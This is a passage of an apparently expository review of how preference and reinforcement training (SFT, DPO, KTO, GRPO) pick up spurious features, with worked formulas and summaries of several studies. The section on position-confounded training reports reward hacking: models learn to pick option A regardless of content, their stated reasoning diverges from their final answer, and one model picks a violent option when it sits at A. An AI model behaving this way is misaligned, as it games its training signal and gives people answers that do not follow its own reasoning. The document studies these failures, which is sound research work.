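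Across the nine data sets, accuracy fell in 12 of the 27 comparisons, rose in 13 and stayed at zero in two. Seven of the falls were larger than two points, all in the late-evidence data set and the three narrow ones.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The arithmetic scores are all multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 problems. With three models and 500 problems each, the random choice of problems could by itself shift the difference between two means by about three points. The results on arithmetic with a keyword therefore rule out a large loss, but not a loss of a point or two.

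The researchers also trained only once for each combination, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. The SFT results on documents hint at the size of this variation. At 10%, the four document data sets should be fairly similar because most of the data in each lacks the planted pattern, yet mean accuracy ranges from 0.399 to 0.466. The rise from 0.399 to 0.423 with planted dates is smaller than that spread, so it is no reason to think that dates help.

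The means also hide changes in individual models. With a keyword in the document task, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with KTO fell from 0.309 to 0.257, while the 70-billion-parameter one rose from 0.349 to 0.372. The keyword may have had a real effect on one model, or the changes may be noise.

### Patterns that force wrong answers

Accuracy can only reveal a shortcut that leads to wrong answers, and most of the planted features don't. "Brunel designed it, and it opened in 1864" is as correct as "Brunel designed it", so a model that had learned to put a year into everything it wrote could still get full marks from the judge. The arithmetic keywords are even less harmful, because nearly any worked solution in English contains "the" or "in", and a model that had learned to include them would hardly need to change its writing.

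Nobody counted how often the trained models' answers contained a planted date or keyword, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the models ignored the feature or learned to add it to answers that were correct anyway.

The data set whose chosen answers are always "no answer" is different because that response is wrong whenever the passage contains the answer. Accuracy fell with all three methods. After SFT at 90%, the largest model did worst, dropping from 0.472 to 0.070. Most of the fall with KTO came from the 8-billion-parameter model, which dropped from 0.297 to 0.069. With DPO, the same model fell from 0.313 to 0.250, and the other two models barely changed.

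This is the paper's clearest evidence that preference training on lopsided data can do harm. Shuieh and colleagues classify the data set as narrow, but if the rejected responses never say "no answer", the phrase also perfectly separates chosen from rejected responses in the affected pairs, as a keyword would. It is less clear what the models wrote. Choi and colleagues report that about 20% of the questions in their collection are unanswerable. On a test with the same mix, a model that always replied "no answer" should score about 0.20, well above the 0.108 measured after SFT. Either the test had fewer unanswerable questions, or the judge was strict, or the models also failed in some other way.

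Late evidence can also force wrong answers, since a model that has learned to look only in the later part of a passage will miss answers near the beginning. If 30% of the test answers were in the first 30% of their passages, and the models trained at 90% missed all of these but did as well as before on the rest, mean accuracy after SFT would fall from 0.439 to 0.307, close to the measured 0.320. This calculation is only suggestive, because Shuieh and colleagues did not break their scores down by answer position, and the models may have become worse at the task in general.

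If it was a shortcut, the model learned it by imitation rather than from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. With DPO and KTO, accuracy on the same data set fell by about one point or less.

SFT accuracy rose by 10 points with the arithmetic data set whose answers run from 1 to 5, although that data set seemed likely to cause the same kind of trouble. The problem about Janessa's baseball cards suggests why the expected harm didn't appear. Its prompt includes an instruction to do the division that brings the answer into range, and the chosen solution works through every step, ending with that division. A model can fit such examples by doing the arithmetic and following the prompt, and it will then correctly handle a problem without that instruction. This doesn't explain why accuracy rose. Perhaps the solutions with an added division were newly written and made better training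 text than the rest, but nobody has tested this.

### What the published pairs teach

The paper prints one pair from each task, and all three make poor examples of a spurious feature.

The pair with a date concerns the motorcycle racer Marc Marquez. The prompt gives a long passage about his career and asks, "When did he debut in a world championship?" The chosen response says he debuted on 13 April 2008. The rejected response says he was the youngest Spanish rider to reach a podium. Because the correct answer is a date, a model that learns from this pair to answer "when" questions with dates has learned the intended criterion.

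A single example can't show how common such pairs are. But the answers in this collection are excerpts from the passage, so the easiest way to get chosen answers with dates is to pick questions whose answers already contain a date, and many of those questions will be about time. If Shuieh and colleagues built the data set this way, which is an inference from one printed pair, it differs a great deal from their own illustration, where the date is random and irrelevant. That would be another reason for accuracy to hold up.

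In the pair from the instruction task, the prompt asks for coherent text in which every sentence has at most 12 words and ends with "upon". The chosen response has three short sentences that all end with "upon", such as "The sun rises high in the sky upon." The rejected response has two short sentences, and only one ends that way. The chosen response is better because it follows the explicit instruction about endings.

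Both responses also stay within the 12-word limit, so the ending is the only instruction on which they differ. The data set's name, "max words vs all ends", suggests that one constraint was meant as the criterion and the other as the distraction, but the pair doesn't show which. The same response would be preferred whether the criterion was obeying the sentence ending or obeying every constraint.

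The accuracy scores for this data set don't help either, because they have almost no room to fall. All three models scored zero in both versions after SFT, and the means after KTO were 0.001 and 0.002. In the other data set with a sentence ending, nearly all of DPO's mean of 0.119 comes from the smallest model, which scored 0.340, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.003. It would be odd for a model that large to fail almost every time to avoid a word or keep its sentences short. A fault in the prompts or scoring rules seems at least as likely as a lack of ability. Either way, the scores provide very little evidence about spurious features.

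The arithmetic pair has a different flaw, which is that the rejected solution is unfinished rather than wrong. It contains the same correct steps as the chosen solution, up to Janessa's 20 remaining cards, but ends with a statement that the next step is to divide by 20. It also opens with an introductory sentence that the chosen solution lacks. From this pair, a model could learn to complete the calculation or to skip the introduction, and the planted restriction on the size of the answer is a third feature it could learn from.

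### No clean starting point

Shuieh and colleagues had no version of the data without the pattern, and they don't report how the three models scored before training. All their comparisons are therefore between data with some contamination and data with a lot of it.

The 10% version may be enough to teach a shortcut. If the other pairs are ties, it contains no counterexamples to the rule "prefer the answer with the date", and in the linear model the date's weight still grows without limit, though more slowly at first than at 90%. A model that had already learned the shortcut at 10% would perform no worse at 90%, so comparing the two would make the shortcut look harmless even if it wasn't.

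For arithmetic, published scores from other organisations can stand in for the missing baseline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, gives 84.5% on GSM8K for the 8-billion-parameter instruct model and 95.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. NVIDIA's *Model Information* lists 77.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The next table compares these figures with the scores after training with a keyword in 10% of the data.

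| Model | As released | After KTO | After DPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 77.7% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 84.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 53.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 95.1% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 65.6% |

The comparison is rough because the published scores come from prompts with eight worked examples, and different prompts can easily shift a score by several points. That alone could explain the gaps of 3 to 10 points for KTO and DPO, but it is much less likely to explain the gap of about 30 points after SFT.

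The document task has no such stand-in, but its scores vary little across conditions. DPO produced a mean accuracy between 0.301 and 0.311 in seven of the eight conditions, and KTO stayed between 0.290 and 0.317 in the same seven. The exception is the 90% version of "no answer", where DPO's mean was 0.284. The scores could be this similar because training made the models robust to the planted patterns, or because it hardly changed the models, in which case they already scored about 0.31 before training.

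The training settings make the second reading plausible, but it is still an inference. All three methods used the Adam optimiser, which keeps each parameter's step roughly in proportion to a setting called the learning rate. SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times DPO's, and SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO made one. Given the same number of pairs, SFT could therefore move the parameters about 20 times as far. KTO's learning rate was somewhat higher than DPO's, and KTO gets two training examples from each pair, so it could move the parameters about three times as far as DPO could.

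The number of updates was probably small as well. Each update used 512 examples. GSM8K's training set has 7,473 problems, according to *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024). If Shuieh and colleagues made one pair from each problem, a full run of DPO on arithmetic took 15 updates. The document data sets could have been larger, since their source has more than 80,000 training questions, but the paper doesn't give their size.

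In the three data sets where the scores moved most, the changes follow the order one would expect from these settings. As the share of "no answer" rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy changed by 36 points with SFT, 11 with KTO and 2.5 with DPO. The changes were 12, 1.2 and 0.4 points for late evidence, and 10, 5 and 0.8 for answers from 1 to 5. A difference in the amount of training would produce this order even if no method were more robust than another. The "no answer" results limit this explanation, however. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell to 0.069 with KTO, so the training was certainly heavy enough to teach one fixed two-word reply, though it may still have been too light to teach a subtler preference for dates.

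Shuieh and colleagues also tested only written answers. A DPO-trained model's implicit rewards could favor dates even if its answers show no such preference.

### Why the methods differed

The larger differences are between methods. On the document data sets with a keyword or a date, SFT scored between 0.40 and 0.47, and DPO and KTO scored between 0.30 and 0.32. But on arithmetic, SFT scored lower than the other two, with 0.54 to 0.64 against 0.75 to 0.81 for DPO and KTO.

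Shuieh and colleagues suspect that SFT does well on document tasks because learning to reproduce a whole correct answer helps a model attend to the useful parts of the passage, while preference methods might put too much weight on any token pattern that correlates with the correct label. For arithmetic, they propose that comparing pairs teaches a model to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. They conclude that SFT is more susceptible to shortcuts in arithmetic and that preference methods can be more vulnerable to surface cues in documents.

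These explanations rest on the accuracy figures alone, because no experiment in the paper isolates any of the proposed causes. Parts of the first table also count against them. If DPO had put too much weight on the planted keyword, it should have fallen further behind SFT as the keyword became more common, but the gap in that data set was 16 points at both 10% and 90%. If SFT were especially prone to shortcuts in arithmetic, its accuracy should have dropped as the planted pattern spread, but it rose in both arithmetic data sets. KTO's results count against the idea about comparing pairs, because KTO never compares two responses and still did better than DPO in three of the four arithmetic conditions.

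One problem is that the paper uses accuracy to measure both how well a method performs overall and how well it resists the planted pattern. A method can score low for reasons unrelated to the pattern, so only the change in accuracy between 10% and 90% shows how well it resists the pattern. Shuieh and colleagues say the experiment is about the relative changes, but their conclusions about the methods rely heavily on the absolute scores.

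A simpler possible explanation for SFT's low arithmetic scores is that further SFT often damages a model that has already been through post-training. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama instruct model on human-written solutions to the GSM8K test problems, then tested it on the same problems. After the first full pass, accuracy had dropped well below where it started, even though the model had just seen the answers. Accuracy recovered only when the model began to memorise them. The paper suggests that the model first picked up superficial traits of the solutions, which are very terse.

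*How2Everything* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another task, writing step-by-step instructions for everyday goals. SFT lowered the scores of all three instruct models by 1 to 8 points, while the scores of models that had only been pretrained changed by about a point at most. According to the paper, this is probably because SFT teaches a model to imitate one way of writing a procedure, whereas any procedure without a serious mistake counts as correct.

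Neither study planted a spurious feature. If the same thing happened to Shuieh and colleagues' models, the advantage of DPO and KTO on arithmetic would mostly reflect damage from SFT, and it would also appear without a planted pattern in the data. The comparison is imperfect because their training text may have been less terse than in *Learning on the Job*. At least the solutions with an added division can't be the original human ones.

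A similar explanation could account for SFT's lead on documents. Answers in that collection are short excerpts, averaging about 15 tokens, and a fifth of the questions call for "no answer". SFT teaches these conventions directly. A chat model that DPO had barely changed would keep answering in its own way, and might seldom say that a passage doesn't contain the answer. Following the conventions could easily raise the score by 16 points.

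The conventions may also explain why every method scored below 0.5. Choi and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand and found that around four in ten referred back to earlier turns of the conversation. One example is "Which led to what?" The prompt Shuieh and colleagues print contains the passage and one question, with no earlier turns. If all their prompts look like this, many of the questions would be hard for anyone to answer.

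### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better experiment would use questions that a date doesn't answer, such as who designed the Clifton bridge. Researchers would write a correct and an incorrect response of similar length, then add a true but irrelevant sentence, "It opened in 1864", to the correct one. The date would be the only planted difference between them.

The experiment needs a control data set with the same number of dates, split evenly between chosen and rejected responses regardless of their quality. A model trained on the control data would see dates equally often but could not use them to predict the label. Any difference between the two models would come from the link between date and label, not from exposure to dates. The planted share should run from 0% to 100% in several steps. The remaining pairs should be ties, and the researchers should report their composition.

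To test whether training was too light, the experimenters would check how many training pairs a DPO-trained model ranks correctly by its implicit reward, and try several learning rates. If a model hasn't learned to rank its own training pairs, the absence of a shortcut is not evidence of robustness. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show which differences exceed the noise, and scoring the starting model would show what training changed.

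Four measurements would then take the place of the single accuracy score:

- how often the model writes a date in answer to questions that don't need one
- how its implicit reward changes when someone adds a date to a response and alters nothing else
- how often it ranks an incorrect answer with a date above a correct answer without one, which is the reversed test
- how often its written answers are correct

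SFT trains only on chosen responses, so its first measurement should instead be compared with the share of those responses that contain a date.

If a DPO-trained model writes more dates than its control and gives dated responses a higher implicit reward, it has learned the feature. If it still chooses the correct answer in the reversed test, the criterion has a stronger influence than the date. If it fails that test, the date has become a shortcut, even if the model's written answers are as accurate as before. If the model ranks its training pairs correctly but matches the control on all four measurements, it has learned the criterion, even though the date fitted the training data equally well. In the linear model, that could happen only if the network already had a much stronger signal for correctness than for dates.

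Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. Moya and colleagues ran a reversed test on a small Llama model that chooses between hotels. Others have trained models on the same data with different methods and counted how often a planted feature appeared in the models' output.

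## What different training methods learn from the same pairs

Shuieh and colleagues found that SFT performed better on documents and that DPO and KTO performed better on arithmetic, but accuracy alone couldn't show what the models had learned about the planted features. Other researchers have measured the learned feature directly, by counting how often it appears in a model's output or by checking how a reward model scores responses that have it. The training methods take different information from the same data, so knowing what each one compares makes these results easier to follow.

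### What each method compares

Suppose every chosen answer has three bold headings, every rejected answer has two, and the model already writes an average of 5.9 per answer. In the log-linear model, the number of headings is a feature with one weight. The table shows which way each method pushes that weight in the first training step, leaving out positive constants.

| Method | What it compares | First step for the heading weight |
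|---|---|---|
| SFT | Chosen answers with the model's own average | 3 − 5.9 = −2.9 |
| DPO | Chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| KTO, both groups weighted equally | Each labelled group with the model's own average | (3 − 5.9) − (2 − 5.9) = +1 |
| KTO, desirable answers weighted double | The same | 2 × (3 − 5.9) − (2 − 5.9) = −1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own high-scoring and low-scoring answers | Depends on the score |

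SFT pulls the model towards three headings, and the pull fades as the model gets there.

The model's own average number of headings cancels out of the DPO step, so pairs with 30 headings against 29 would give exactly the same push as pairs with 3 against 2. The push fades only as the model's margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows, so it doesn't stop when the model reaches the number of headings in the chosen answers.

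KTO starts out in the same direction as DPO if desirable and undesirable examples count equally. But it weights the two groups separately, and developers can also give it more of one than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues matched DPO's performance with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. If desirable answers count double, the linear model predicts that KTO will at first make the language model write fewer headings, even though the labels favour more. Nobody seems to have tested this.

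Reinforcement learning doesn't need responses written in advance. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the current model writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average score, and makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, a 2026 paper on training models to do physics calculations, works through the case where each answer is simply right or wrong. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, each right answer gets a score of $1 - p$ after the subtraction and each wrong one gets $-p$. In the log-linear model, the push on a feature's weight is then

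$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar\phi_{\text{right}} - \bar\phi_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the feature's average in each group. (GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.) This is a difference again, but between answers that the model itself has just written. A feature that the model never writes can't gain weight this way, and a prompt that the model always answers correctly teaches it nothing. Preference pairs come into it only when the score comes from a reward model trained on them.

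### From three headings to eighty-one

The numbers in the table come from an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added a request for bolded sections to ordinary prompts. To make the training answers, they had the same model answer each prompt with an exact number of sections and checked the count with a pattern-matching rule. One model wrote both answers in every pair, so the answers didn't also differ in authorship. After training, the researchers counted the bolded sections in answers to new prompts.

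| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three sections lowered the section count, while DPO with the same chosen answers raised it almost 14-fold. DPO on control pairs with equal counts barely changed it, so the rise came from the difference in section count between chosen and rejected answers, not from DPO itself or from seeing bold text.

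A slight preference for one more heading can raise the average from 5.9 headings to 81.1, because it applies again at every heading. Suppose the model has a fixed chance of adding another heading each time it could stop. An average of 5.9 means a chance of 85.5%, and an average of 81.1 means 98.8%. In a log-linear policy, a weight of 0.14 per heading is enough for that change. With $\beta$ at 1, the same weight gives an answer with three headings only a 54% chance of beating one with two.

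The reversed preference looks weaker because a count can't fall below zero. On the same assumption, lowering the count from 5.9 to 1.1 takes a weight of −0.49, which is a bigger change to the model than the one that produced 81.1.

If SFT copied the number of sections in its training data, the model trained on nine-section answers should have averaged about nine, but it averaged 24.6. A few answers with extremely many sections could have raised the mean, though Geng and colleagues don't discuss this. They also tried several training settings and kept the one that did best on a validation set. If "best" meant the most headings, this selection would favour runs that overshot, and it would inflate DPO's 81.1 as well. SFT behaves more as expected in the two cases where the data had fewer headings than the model's own answers.

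The DPO runs made one pass through 16,384 pairs in batches of 32, or 512 updates. They used a version of the DPO loss that divides each log ratio by the length of the response, so the model couldn't widen the margin just because one response had more tokens.

This is good evidence that DPO can push a separating feature far past anything in its training data. Geng and colleagues defined a better answer as one with more bold headings, and the prompts asked for bold sections, so there was no other criterion for the feature to displace.

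However, the model learned an easy way to meet that definition. In the printed example, a question about paths through a graph, the count rises from 5 to 89 because nearly every word is in bold. A reader would hardly call these bold words sections. Extra headings and extra bold markers appeared together in every training pair, and the model produced the markers. The text between the markers also became hard to follow, but the experiment measured only the count.

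DPO can extrapolate a difference in quality as readily as a difference in formatting, which makes it useful when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public set of chat preference pairs, and removed the answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, because it learned to imitate weaker models. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average to 59.0. The headings experiment was a toy test of the idea that DPO can extrapolate the difference within a pair. The same idea led the researchers to pair a larger model's answers with a smaller model's.

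### A small difference in length

Headings separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly in the headings experiment, but real preference data is messier. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) examined response length in two sets of human judgements. The average chosen response was only 5% longer than the average rejected one in Anthropic's dialogue data (79.6 against 75.7) and 8% longer in a set of summaries of Reddit posts (37.9 against 35.2). In both sets, the length distributions of chosen and rejected responses overlapped almost entirely.

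After standard DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were well outside the range of lengths it had trained on. Models with a smaller $\beta$ wrote longer answers. DPO can greatly amplify a feature even when that feature doesn't separate the pairs well.

Length isn't a clearly spurious feature, since annotators may have preferred longer answers for being more complete. But the model can't have learned to write at twice the usual length from examples in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that weaker models extrapolated along length much more than stronger ones. It suggests that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to its reference model during training. The length results alone don't establish this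 hypothesis.

### Two reward models, one data set

Razin and colleagues showed that an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model learn different things even when they start from the same network and differ only in how they compute the reward. They worked out how one training step on one pair changes the reward of another response.

An explicit reward model computes $r(x, y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$. Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation, the list of numbers with which the network encodes the prompt and the whole response, and $u$ is a list of trainable weights. Razin and colleagues assume that the representations stay fixed. A step with learning rate $\eta$ on a pair $(x, y_c, y_r)$ then changes the reward of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

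$$\Delta r(x', y') = \eta\, g\; h_{x',y'} \cdot \big(h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}\big)$$

The factor $g$ is $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$, as in the log-linear model. A new response's reward goes up if the network's representation of it is more similar to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. The response's exact words affect this change only through the representation, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gets a similar change.

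The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and so is its change. To a close approximation, it is

$$\Delta r(x', y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y_c)\; h'_k \cdot h^c_l \;-\; \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y_r)\; h'_k \cdot h^r_l\Big]$$

Here $h'_k$ represents everything before token $k$ of the new response, and $h^c_l$ and $h^r_l$ represent everything before token $l$ of the chosen and rejected responses. The formula compares every position in the new response with every position in the training pair. The coefficient $\rho_{kl}$ depends on the tokens at the two positions and is positive if they are the same. It tends to be negative if they are different tokens that would each be likely in the other's place, such as synonyms. When it is negative, similar contexts lower the reward of the new response instead of raising it.

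The reason is that probabilities must sum to one. Imagine a model that answers a question with a single word: "yes" 40% of the time, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "nope" 10%. It now takes a DPO step on a pair that prefers "yes" to "no". Up to a common positive factor, the formula gives these changes in implicit reward:

| Word | Change |
|---|---|
| yes | +0.8 |
| no | −1.2 |
| certainly | −0.2 |
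| nope | −0.2 |

"Certainly" means the same as the chosen answer, but it loses exactly as much reward as "nope", so the step doesn't teach the model which of the two is better. An explicit reward model would learn to score "certainly" above "nope" if the network represents "certainly" as closer to "yes" and "nope" as closer to "no".

Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses with fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 0.5 however long training continues. In the same setting, the explicit reward model eventually correctly ranks every pair that the max-margin solution for the training representations ranks correctly.

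They then tested longer replies and trained all the parameters. Each prompt asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing replies, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". The agreeing reply was always chosen. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, with three random seeds each, and also tested the reward models on paraphrases.

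| Replies in the test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 1.0 | 0.019 |

This is close to example B in a real language model. The meaning of the replies and their particular words each separated the training pairs perfectly, so a model could fit the labels using either. Unlike the implicit reward models, the explicit ones ranked new replies by meaning.

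A score of 0.02 is odd, though, because a model that had learned nothing about the paraphrases should score about 0.5, and these models ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The wording of the paraphrases may explain this. Both agreeing paraphrases begin "My response would be", and the only original replies that begin with "My" are rejected ones. Neither disagreeing paraphrase begins like a rejected reply. Training that makes "My" less likely as a first word would therefore lower the reward of every agreeing paraphrase. If so, the result still shows a token-level shortcut, but other paraphrases could have given a very different score.

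### Where the implicit reward does better

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison on more realistic data. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. To test them on different subjects, they used math and code problems from two benchmarks, RewardBench and RewardMATH.

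| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 |

The explicit reward models did better on all four versions of the chat data. On new subjects, the implicit ones tied once and did better twice, by 22 points in one case. Razin and colleagues leave open why. Explicit reward models are therefore not always better than implicit ones.

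The chat results also support the theory less directly than they seem to. With paraphrased responses, the explicit reward models lost 6.5 points and the implicit ones lost 6.7. Translation into French hurt the explicit models more. Most of the gap between the two types was already there with the original wording. Razin and colleagues explain this by noting that the test responses are already new wordings of familiar kinds of content. That is plausible, but it means the extra paraphrasing adds little evidence.

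Their mathematics experiment is more persuasive. After training on RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit reward models both scored 0.97 on held-out problems from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the explicit models scored 0.988 and the implicit ones 0.515, which is close to chance.

An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller gap. Implicit and explicit reward models did about equally well on held-out data from the training source. When the prompts or responses came from elsewhere, the implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The size of the gap evidently depends heavily on the data.

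One rival explanation is that a DPO-trained model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this by having models find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones. Yet they failed to write a single valid route, so learning to rank responses evidently doesn't require learning to write them.

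### When the right answer is always A

Models can learn a shortcut from reinforcement learning even when a program checks their answers and every score is correct, as Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) showed in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. The program's scores don't depend on style, which makes this method seem safer than preference training. The researchers turned GSM8K arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO. In one version of the 1,266 training questions, the correct answer was always option A. In the control version, the same answers appeared in shuffled positions. The test had 135 new questions with shuffled positions.

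Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after the control training and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about what it would get by always choosing A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models, however, kept high accuracy and didn't favour A much.

The models didn't prefer A at the outset. Mishra and colleagues used validation questions with shuffled answer positions to track the preference during training, and noted when each model first chose A at least 75% of the time. Susceptible models shifted rapidly, but the timing varied considerably between models and between random seeds of the same model. The final results varied too. In Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 4.4% of answers had the right number in the reasoning but the wrong option at the end, with a standard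 deviation of 6.5 points across seeds. Some runs must therefore have been affected much more than others, and a single run could easily have missed or exaggerated the problem.

The formula for GRPO suggests one reason for the larger models' resistance. In training, every right answer chose A and no wrong answer did, so the difference between the groups was as large as possible. But the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 when a model gets half the questions right to 0.05 when it gets 95% right. A strong model makes few mistakes that could teach it the shortcut. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B could also score 82% and still learned the shortcut.

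The order of training may have encouraged models to learn the shortcut. In the first stage, models gave only a letter. In the second, they wrote their reasoning after the answer, and in the third, they wrote it before. For much of training, then, a model had to pick an option before writing out any working, when position was easier to use than arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues don't report a run without the early stages, so it is unknown how much those stages contributed.

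Many of the models could still do the arithmetic. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. An automatic check of the last number in the reasoning found this mismatch in 19% of that model's answers after the biased training and in none after the control training. A language model used as a judge found it in 66% and 6%. The rate was higher after the biased training by both measures, but the size of the increase differed widely between them.

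The bias toward option A also spread beyond arithmetic. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the same model picked killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This difference shows that the model was choosing by position. After 200 more steps of training with shuffled positions, it still picked killing 70% of the time when that was option A, although several other models had largely recovered on the arithmetic test.

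This study has no preference pairs, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those for DPO. It does show that contrast between a model's own answers is enough to teach a shortcut. Accurate scoring doesn't prevent this, because the checker never had to mark an A wrong.

A feature can also become more common under reinforcement learning because it helps. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. They used GRPO in the direct mode and rewarded only correct final answers. As the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as common. Among the model's answers to the same question, those GRPO favoured looked more like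 its long reasoning. When the researchers reset the part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes, 75% of the improvement disappeared. The style accompanied real reasoning, so its increase alone doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut.

### Shared signals and different risks

DPO, KTO, explicit reward models and GRPO all learn from contrasts, so each can give weight to any feature that differs consistently between better and worse responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer some evidence that the exact form of the contrast often matters little. They tested a simplified reinforcement learning method that used a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. However, they measured the general quality of the answers, not the use of any particular feature.

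SFT fails in different ways from DPO because it trains only on the chosen responses. If every response in a data set contains a date, chosen and rejected alike, SFT teaches the model to write dates, while DPO has no difference to learn from. If only the rejected responses contain dates, DPO teaches the model to avoid dates, but SFT never trains on those responses. Balancing a feature within pairs therefore protects a model trained with DPO much better than one trained with SFT, where the feature's frequency among chosen responses matters.

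The methods also differ in whether they train on new answers from the model. DPO uses a fixed set of responses, so nothing in the data corrects a model that has started to put every word in bold. Reinforcement learning scores the answers the model writes during training. A good scorer would penalise the bold text as soon as it appeared, but a reward model that had learned from the same pairs to give higher scores to formatting such as headings would reward it and make the problem worse.

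No one has yet trained models with all four methods on the same preference pairs and measured the same planted feature in each. Shuieh and colleagues compared three methods but didn't count the feature. Geng and colleagues counted it for SFT and DPO, Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward, and Mishra and colleagues studied reinforcement learning alone. We can predict from these results which direction each method will push a feature, but we can't rank the methods by how often they produce a harmful shortcut.

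## How the way pairs are built creates separating features

Preference data can contain a spurious feature that predicts the label almost perfectly, without anyone adding it on purpose. Developers often have one language model write every chosen response and another write every rejected one. Any pattern found only in one model's responses then predicts the label, whether or not it makes the responses better.

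Language models have many such habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text. It was highly accurate across many combinations of models. For post-trained models, it did better than chance using only the first few tokens of a response.

Geng and colleagues proposed the two-model recipe as a cheap way to make preference pairs. The usual approach is to collect responses from many models and have a strong model judge them, which cost about $10,000 for the open model Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues instead have a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer every prompt, and label the larger model's response as chosen without comparing the two. The larger model is better on average, so most of the labels should be correct.

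### How a habit becomes a predictor

Curci and colleagues worked out how well a habit separates the pairs when each side has a single generator, meaning the model that wrote the responses. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have some feature, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected generator. Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to both shares, so they cancel in the difference:

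$$p_c - p_r = P(\text{only chosen has it}) - P(\text{only rejected has it})$$

Since ties count as half, separation accuracy is ½ plus half this difference. The absolute value covers habits of the rejected generator:

$$\text{separation accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen generator puts its final answer in bold 90% of the time and the rejected generator does so 20% of the time. The gap is 0.70, so the separation accuracy is 0.85. If the two models write independently, only the chosen response has the bold answer in 72% of pairs, only the rejected one has it in 2%, and the other 26% are ties. Picking the response with the bold answer, and picking at random when there is a tie, is right in 72% of pairs plus half of the ties, which is again 85%. Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the formula holds without it.

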